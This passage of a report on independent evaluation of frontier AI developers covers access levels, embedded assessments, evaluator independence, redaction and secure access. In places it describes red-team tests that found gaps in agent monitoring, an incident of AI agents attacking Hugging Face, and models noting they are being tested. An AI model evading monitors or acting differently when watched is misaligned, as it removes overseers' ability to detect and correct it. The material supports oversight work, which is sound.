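| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Models whose release depends on the result, or whose abilities have changed sharply |

These levels are Charnock and colleagues' reading of the Code, and they accept that others may read it differently. A stricter reading is easy to defend. According to the recitals in the European Commission's text, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On this scale, many new frontier models would need AL2, and AL1 would be the exception. The Code also lists activations among its examples of adequate access, whereas the researchers put them at AL3. They think frontier companies could provide AL2 today.

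In practice, access is uneven at every level. The companies that gave evaluators a week allowed far less time than AL1 specifies, even when they met AL1 in other respects. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that allowed more than 20 business days, although xAI's reported five weeks of access to Grok 4 would be an exception. An evaluator can therefore use the table as a checklist in negotiations and report each row separately instead of claiming a single level.

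### Four levels of assurance

An access level describes what evaluators receive, but how far to trust their conclusion also depends on how long they worked, what they checked for themselves and whether they accounted for possible dishonesty. In the paper that AVERI led, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to convey that degree of trust. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026 and assume substantial investment.

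| Level | Length and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access, some company documents and statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | Already |
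| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, logs, internal records, interviews across departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; failure to follow policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
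| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems | Entirely new ways to cheat; compromised hardware suppliers | Possibly late 2027 |

The biggest practical difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is that AAL-1 auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, while AAL-2 auditors gather direct evidence. For instance, they may rerun some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could then conclude that the company followed its release procedure for a particular launch, which an AAL-1 audit could not establish.

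At AAL-3 everything the company does is open to examination, and conclusions lapse automatically when something important changes. At AAL-4, which uses ideas from arms control, auditors assume that a well-funded company or state may be trying to cheat. This level might one day be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues think audits of frontier AI should reach at least AAL-1, and the leading developers should soon aim for AAL-2.

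The scale assumes that depth, breadth and duration increase together, but in practice they often don't. An evaluator may have deep access to one system for three weeks and learn nothing about the rest of the company. So the label is useful only alongside a plain description of the work, as the two main pilots of embedded assessment show.

### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They can test claims about the company's live safeguards that outsiders with only an API connection can't check, such as that its monitoring covers a certain kind of work or that staff act on warnings. Embedded evaluators may still miss problems outside the agreed scope, and employees may behave differently when they know someone is watching.

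The developer also has more at stake here. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets or see systems unrelated to the review. They may also create evidence that could hurt the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites the case of Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, developers that admit evaluators take on risks that their more secretive rivals avoid.

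In the first pilot, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks on site at Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The employee found gaps both in how much of the agents' activity the system watched and in how reliably it recognised bad behaviour. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that inside access made a difference. Anthropic fixed another problem within 24 hours of hearing about it.

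The pilot was small, however, and covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring. METR's public account does not mention any test of what happens after the system raises an alarm. METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up. The results support the claim that this part of the system had serious weaknesses in March, but they don't show how well Anthropic's monitoring works overall or whether it has improved since.

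The second pilot was an investigation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, studying what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. OpenAI gave the evaluators about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The evaluators took no payment, but they accepted free use of AI models, which came to about $400,000.

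The evaluators' visit was originally planned to last two days. OpenAI then invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about how it had put the data together and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts. These extra visits filled gaps and corrected mistakes. The evaluators didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name, and they would have published that error if they had left after the first two days.

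Even so, the investigation had large limits. OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes were out of scope, as were earlier incidents during training, so the report doesn't cover whether the company responded well. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the evaluators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and the transcripts lacked an estimated 10% of agent activity. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR called "often-unreliable". OpenAI could redact most non-public information, but METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted it.

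The pilots show that developers can host outside evaluators at short notice and that the evaluators find useful information. But the pilots lasted only a few weeks in total, and both companies took part voluntarily. METR has since reported a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, and Anthropic now has a standing arrangement with six METR employees.

### Designing an embedded assessment

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, sets out what a developer and an evaluator should agree on before work begins: scope, evidence, duration, timing, publication terms, security, independence and how to handle serious findings. Its lead author, Jacob Charnock, also led the work on EU access levels.

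The paper recommends starting with three areas of risk from AI used inside the company. Evaluators would examine how the developer monitors its agents, what restrictions keep those agents away from sensitive systems, and whether models develop bad tendencies at any point in their training and use. The last is the hardest to examine from outside, because problems that appear during training may not be visible in the finished model. For example, while OpenAI trained o3, the share of cases in which it wrote about being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. Developers who don't want outsiders in their training systems could begin by running the evaluators' tests themselves on versions of the model saved during training. That would be cheap, but the evaluators would have to trust the company to run the tests properly.

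In a post quoted by Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued that a check just before release comes too late because a capable misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests.

GovAI's researchers want evaluators to combine evidence from direct tests, conversations with staff and internal records, since each can expose errors in the others. For example, a policy may require someone to review every alarm within an hour, but the engineers on duty may explain that they often skip some, and the logs may show how many. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work. If they ask for more, the developer should agree unless it has a specific reason to refuse. If it refuses, it should tell them why.

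A fixed evaluation period is easy to budget for, but evaluators may run out of time just as they find something. A flexible period lasts until they have answered the agreed questions. This suits unfamiliar systems, but the work can drag on without a clear stopping rule. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a continuous presence, because companies change their internal models and controls so often that findings soon go out of date. Other industries already do this. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

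If evaluators can't be at the company continuously, the timing of their visits matters. A developer that chooses the timing may invite them only when it expects good news. Regular visits prevent that but give staff time to tidy up beforehand. Visits after an incident or a major change use scarce evaluators where they are most useful, but rely on the company to report the event honestly. Unannounced inspections, which nuclear and food inspectors use, show normal conditions best, but they are awkward to arrange when every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop. GovAI's researchers suggest regular visits, with extra ones after serious events, as a stopgap.

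Continuous assessment is the right aim for the few developers with the most capable internal models, but evaluators can't yet provide it everywhere. Placing six people at Anthropic is a large commitment for an organisation of METR's size. If every leading developer asked for the same, evaluators would have to give up much of their other work, including tests of developers that refuse to give outsiders access. Regular visits to several companies may then reduce risk more than a permanent team at one.

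*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes steps for evaluators to take if a company ignores a serious finding. They would first report it to a named senior employee responsible for safety, who must oversee the response. Especially serious or unresolved problems should go to the board or another oversight body. Exceptional cases would go to a government agency, but the researchers concede that this will be hard to arrange while companies take part voluntarily. METR's public report on the Anthropic pilot describes no such formal procedure. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings, but it is unclear what the evaluators could have done if it had refused to fix a problem.

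## Keeping the evaluator impartial

A developer that invites outside evaluators usually picks them, agrees with them on the subject, reads their report before anyone else and decides whether to ask them back. These terms give evaluators reasons to go easy on the developer. Honest evaluators can still do good work, but readers can't tell from the finished report whether the evaluators were lenient. Readers can at least check who chose the evaluator, who paid, who decided what to publish, who could cut text, where the staff worked before and afterwards, and who could end the access.

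### Evidence from financial and pollution audits

The best-known failure of impartiality comes from accounting. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after years of hiding its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from consulting and other work. These fees were less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but they mattered a great deal to the Houston office that did the audit. Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to some of Enron's practices, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

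The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it requires a committee of the board, rather than the managers, to choose the auditor. If a member of the audit team takes a top finance job at the client, the audit firm generally has to give up the audit for a year.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), found no significant link between the consulting fees a client paid its auditor and the auditor's willingness to warn that the client might fail. They thought fear of lawsuits and a ruined reputation kept auditors honest. AI evaluators also have reputations to lose, but so far they face little risk of being sued over a lenient report.

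Stronger evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where heavily polluting factories need a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative on 473 plants over two years, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

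Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air), but repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Plants under the new rules also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. The difference held when the researchers compared the same auditors under both sets of rules, so it did not come from hiring more honest people.

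AI evaluators are probably susceptible to the same pressures, but the Gujarat remedy is hard to copy. The researchers changed several things at once, so the results don't show what central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. A second team can check a plant's emissions by putting a probe in the same chimney, but two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because they used different prompts or computing budgets. Random assignment also needs plenty of interchangeable auditors, and qualified AI testers are scarce. The law required the plants to accept an audit, while most AI companies can still refuse an evaluator they dislike.

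AI evaluators could also be biased toward overstating risk. A factory's auditor had nothing to gain from exaggerating, but an evaluator whose donors worry about catastrophe might benefit from an alarming result. Central payment wouldn't fix that if the money came from the same donors. Having another team repeat a sample of the tests would help with bias in either direction, so it is perhaps the most useful part of the experiment for AI.

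### Choosing the evaluators and their subject

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. METR will examine reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour. The terms in the table come mainly from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes them at length.

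| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader test of monitoring is still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
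| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These are credible organisations, and no law forced OpenAI to invite them. But the agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised assessors in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can also ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not already approved.

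Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Some vetting is hard to avoid when assessors will see unreleased models. But a developer could limit itself to rejecting named people for stated security reasons, and the evaluator could publish the number of rejections.

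The choice of what to test may matter more than the choice of evaluator. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four reports could therefore be impartial and still omit the question on which OpenAI has most to lose.

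An outside body could choose both the evaluator and the subject, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. That would stop the developer from shopping around for an evaluator, but it could put people who don't know the systems in charge of a test. A workable compromise might be for the developer to agree in advance to a pool of qualified evaluators and let someone else choose from it, though the pool would be tiny for now.

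### Who pays

METR has one of the strictest funding rules. By its own account, it takes no payment for its assessments and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It accepts access and a great deal of free model use from the companies. This support is less tempting than a fee because METR uses it up in its work, but losing it would still harm that work. Refusing fees also makes METR depend on donors, who may have their own conflicts of interest.

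In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, through its specialist AI business Faculty, to test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, though it would prefer pooled or government money in the long run, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

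The payment itself doesn't break the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which rule out only payment that depends on the findings. But the letter also calls for evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, and on any ordinary reading, Accenture has such business with Anthropic. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a group with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model.

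Accenture's impartiality depends on how much the people who run the evaluation, and those who decide their pay, would lose if Anthropic were unhappy. Accenture as a whole, with revenue of about $70 billion a year, doesn't depend on one client, but neither did Andersen. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could meet those conditions and still have a reason to keep Anthropic, its partner, happy.

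Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work or reporting its results. Unlike small nonprofits, Accenture has the staff and money to grow quickly. It could reduce its conflict of interest by keeping its evaluators' pay and promotion separate from the sales business and publishing the total it earns from Anthropic. Giving up the sales business would address the conflict more fully, but Accenture would be unlikely to agree to that.

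FrontierMath shows that hidden funding can damage trust even in a test of mathematical ability rather than safety. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released this benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's involvement sooner, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for transparency.

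OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch was keeping back a separate set from OpenAI. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's own score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version and had probably used more computing power and a different selection of problems. But readers had to work this out afterwards. Epoch would have lost very little by disclosing the funding on the first day, unless OpenAI had refused to pay on those terms, in which case the refusal would have been informative.

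### Who decides what to publish

An evaluator that needs the developer's approval to publish can't credibly promise to report bad news. According to two unnamed people in a Reuters story published by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over reports in early October 2026, although the heads of both companies had publicly promised the opposite a few weeks before. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

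On 15 October Anthropic announced a three-tier system for evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. METR, so far the only third-tier evaluator, has similar publishing rights and employee-like access. Reuters places SecureBio in the first tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

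Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. By contrast, the first tier doesn't meet Anthropic's own standard. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers four things necessary for evaluating frontier models, including freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Anthropic's reason for approving reports is that new evaluators are still learning how its models work. That could justify a right to correct factual errors, but it is a weak reason for a veto.

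When Apollo assesses OpenAI, it can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may not cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can still remove the confidential evidence behind a finding, but Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also means that a lone whistleblower's account may never be published.

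METR and Redwood Research had a much more restrictive agreement for their test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, a test that ended in August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Some of this secrecy was sensible, since the full report presumably explained how to get past the monitoring. But readers of the summary can't tell whether it includes the worst finding.

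Changes that the evaluator makes voluntarily are harder to spot than redactions. METR (2026) handled this well in its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. It published the original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed. Publishing both versions takes little extra work and lets anyone see what changed after the company responded.

### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

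The hardest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR spent 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with access to training and computing data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI.

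METR could publish these conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed much of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what they were meant to hide. METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for such an important question. Another expert might also have interpreted the evidence differently.

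Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. He explained them in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that the details were commercially valuable, and that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse.

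The second reason is serious, but it is also convenient, because it applies to almost anything a company would want to hide from competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material it really covers. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, though it isn't obvious which way that would push it, since investors might like to hear that research is speeding up and regulators might not.

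KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other data, and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is good evidence that METR could publish an unwelcome conclusion despite the redactions, but weaker evidence for the acceleration figure itself, which nobody outside the two organisations can recalculate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress, which a reader would need to judge METR's outlook for the next year.

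Not every METR report has this problem. In its four-company risk report of May 2026, METR could state that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A statement like this is the first thing to look for in a redacted report. The November assessment began before the October agreement on embedded evaluators, and McCandlish describes the two as separate. METR's future reports may therefore retain more evidence, because the agreement's redaction categories are narrower.

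A third party could also read the full text and say whether the cuts were reasonable. In 2025, METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the company's choice of cuts. Another evaluator or a government institute could do the same for METR's own reports. Each extra reader makes a leak a little more likely, but the risk seems worth taking for conclusions that might influence national policy.

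### Former employers, friends and donors

Evaluators learn much of what they need by working at AI companies, so nearly every good team includes former employees, such as METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Former employees may want to protect their old colleagues or, if they left on bad terms, punish them. The hope of a future job at an AI company can influence an evaluator more than a past job there, because the evaluator still has something to gain.

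The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, includes a question on whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left a company or are about to join one. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could truthfully answer "No" to the question. METR did disclose the talks, so the problem was more with the standard than with METR's openness. But disclosure did not remove the evaluator's incentive, and METR could have taken the person off the project.

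Bak-Coleman also notes that Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on the May 2026 risk report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his previous job. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. To follow the same rule, evaluators would only have to add a few lines of text. A ban on evaluating a former employer for, say, a year would do more to prevent bias, but it would keep some of the most knowledgeable people away from the systems they understand best. Because there are so few qualified testers, it makes sense to require them to disclose past jobs and to bar them only from evaluating a company with which they are discussing a future job.

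Whole organisations can face the same temptation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor's control. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but an evaluator that might receive another such offer has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

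Friendships are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that under accountants' independence rules METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. Accountants generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

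The most widely read criticism concerned METR's donors. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately relies on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who moved a large holding of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. On this account, METR's funding depends partly on the value of the company it evaluates. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are all in his foundation and do not benefit him personally. The head of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker linked to Moskovitz, said his organisation had not received the shares. Critics also noted that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

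METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This only partly answers the criticism, which is about donors who own shares. METR's incomplete public list of supporters names neither Moskovitz's foundation nor Coefficient Giving. Even if either did fund METR, it is hard to see how a foundation that owns Anthropic shares would profit much from a favorable review of one risk report. A simple remedy would be for evaluators to ask large donors about their stakes in AI companies and publish the answers, which AEF-1 does not require. But some donors value their privacy and would then give elsewhere.

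Gyges' comparison with accountants fairly shows how far AI evaluation is from an established profession. But applying the accountants' standard strictly today would exclude a large share of the people who can do the work. It would be more realistic for METR to keep staff with close ties to a company off assessments of that company, and to say in each report how many it had excluded.

### Who can end the access

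Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, which Gyges considers a fatal weakness. The company has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners after a bad report.

An evaluator may soften its report without receiving any threat. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face investigation after feedback from OpenAI. According to The Indian Express, they stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. Their admission suggests that this pressure affects even evaluators who take no fee, and it would not show up on a conflict-of-interest form.

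If METR lost access, it could still test American models after release, but it would lose the internal evidence that makes its recent work valuable. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations it carried out from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were done in partnership with developers, and the three done without company involvement were all of Chinese models.

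A contract can reduce the threat by fixing the length of access in advance, allowing early termination only for a serious breach, and letting the evaluator publish the reasons if the company ends it. These terms would also make it harder for developers to remove an evaluator who was careless with secrets. Working for several companies makes an evaluator less dependent on each one. The companies have discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but increase that dependence.

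Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. The three have since argued that OpenAI's terms for outside assessors make it easy for the company to hide things, and that the November agreements are a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access during his last week. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

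Both accounts could be true, since the researchers may have broken a rule at a company that was also reluctant to give outsiders access. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage other staff from sharing information with evaluators. That seems likely whether or not they were justified, because employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to share will tend to say less, especially to an assessor whose conversations OpenAI has to approve.

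The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation, and METR has proposed private interviews with staff. Both would make it harder for a company to trace a genuine leak. Clear rules about what employees may share would reduce that difficulty. Anthropic employees can talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list.

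## Protecting the secrets an evaluator is given

An evaluator with good access soon holds information that thieves, rival companies and foreign governments would want. In an account of two attacks on its own systems, METR (2026) divides its data into four classes. The first is material it has already published. The second covers unpublished results from public models and the API keys (codes that let software use a model) for those models. The third covers outputs from private models, hidden chains of thought, and keys to models that are unreleased or have their safeguards switched off. The fourth and most sensitive includes details of architecture and training, release dates and internal incidents.

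Some of the material evaluators hold is ordinary paperwork. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an Anthropic risk report using evidence that included five passages missing from that report's public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Evaluators also have secrets of their own. They have to keep their hidden test questions from the developer they are testing, which could otherwise train its model on them. Their findings may include a working jailbreak, or evidence that a model can help a novice past a hard step in making a pathogen. The developer needs to know about such findings, but most other people should not see the details.

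### The risks of each kind of access

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identified seven such risks for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

- **Model theft:** someone gets a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by training another model on huge numbers of its answers (distillation).
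- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for instance by adding a backdoor, and the change affects every later user.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the protections without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** a mistake leaves sensitive material open, with no attacker involved.
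- **Credential compromise:** someone steals the logins or keys of a person with access.
- **Access persistence:** access stays live after the work ends, and someone uses it.

An eighth heading, weaponisation, covers using the model to do real harm. Hurel and colleagues treat it as a possible result of the other seven, but they give it its own column in their matrix, which rates each risk for each type of access.

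Their summary lists six types of access and their main text lists seven, but the matrix has eight rows. The extra row is there because the matrix separates training data from evaluation data, which an earlier table in the same report combines. In the version below, a dash marks a combination they labelled "N/A".

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
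|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
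| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"High" means this access is a main route to the harm, and an attacker would find the harm much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Ordinary questioning is rated high for jailbreaks and reading the weights is rated high for theft, even though a developer can patch a jailbreak but can't get stolen weights back.

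A dash doesn't mean the access is safe. The matrix has a dash for stolen credentials under tools and environment, but the earlier table lists login tokens as part of that access and credential theft as one of its risks. Hurel and colleagues also write that stolen credentials and lingering access make every type of access more dangerous.

The evidence is mostly expert opinion. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and civil society, largely through three online workshops between October and December 2025. Google funded the project. The work covers only closed models, and the researchers call their ratings indicative.

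Few of their real cases involve an evaluator. Their example of manipulation is WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, whose maker needed nobody's permission because it was built from an openly available model. The closest case is LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The complete weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The matrix is a good checklist for a negotiation, but it can't show how often evaluators leak secrets.

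### A small evaluator with three offers

Suppose a developer offers a 15-person evaluator (a) API access, (b) permission to fine-tune the model, or (c) read access to the weights.

With API access, the only risk rated high is jailbreaks, which may be what the evaluator is looking for. The medium risks of theft, stolen credentials and lingering access need more attention. A thief with the evaluator's key could collect answers in bulk to train a rival model, and might go unnoticed because evaluators already send so many requests.

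Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, as high risk for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and persistence. They rate reading the weights as high risk only for theft and accidental exposure, so they consider changing the internals the riskiest kind of access. For this evaluator, though, access to the weights (c) is probably more dangerous than fine-tuning (b). Their rating covers everything from limited fine-tuning to full control over the weights, and a developer can let outsiders fine-tune a separate copy on its own servers. The worst outcome is then a harmful copy that the developer can delete, though someone may already have misused it. The developer can't recover weights that have left its premises.

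Most of the controls in the next table come from Hurel and colleagues' list. Their list does not cover model manipulation, the most distinctive risk of fine-tuning, so the isolated copy has to protect against it.

| Offer | Technical controls (developer) | Procedural controls (both) | Contract terms (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) API | A separate login for each tester, protected by a hardware key; request limits that fit the test plan; automatic expiry | Watch for unusual use; close dormant accounts; report jailbreaks privately | No training of other models on the answers; notice of stolen credentials within a set time |
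| (b) Fine-tuning | An isolated copy on the developer's servers, with no link to the public product and no download | Log each training run; delete the altered copies at the end and confirm it | A fixed end date; prompt notice of any dangerous ability |
| (c) Weights | Analysis inside a locked room or secure enclave, with no way to export files | Screen the named staff; log sessions; check what leaves | Protection of trade secrets; rules for notes; a waiting period before joining a competitor |

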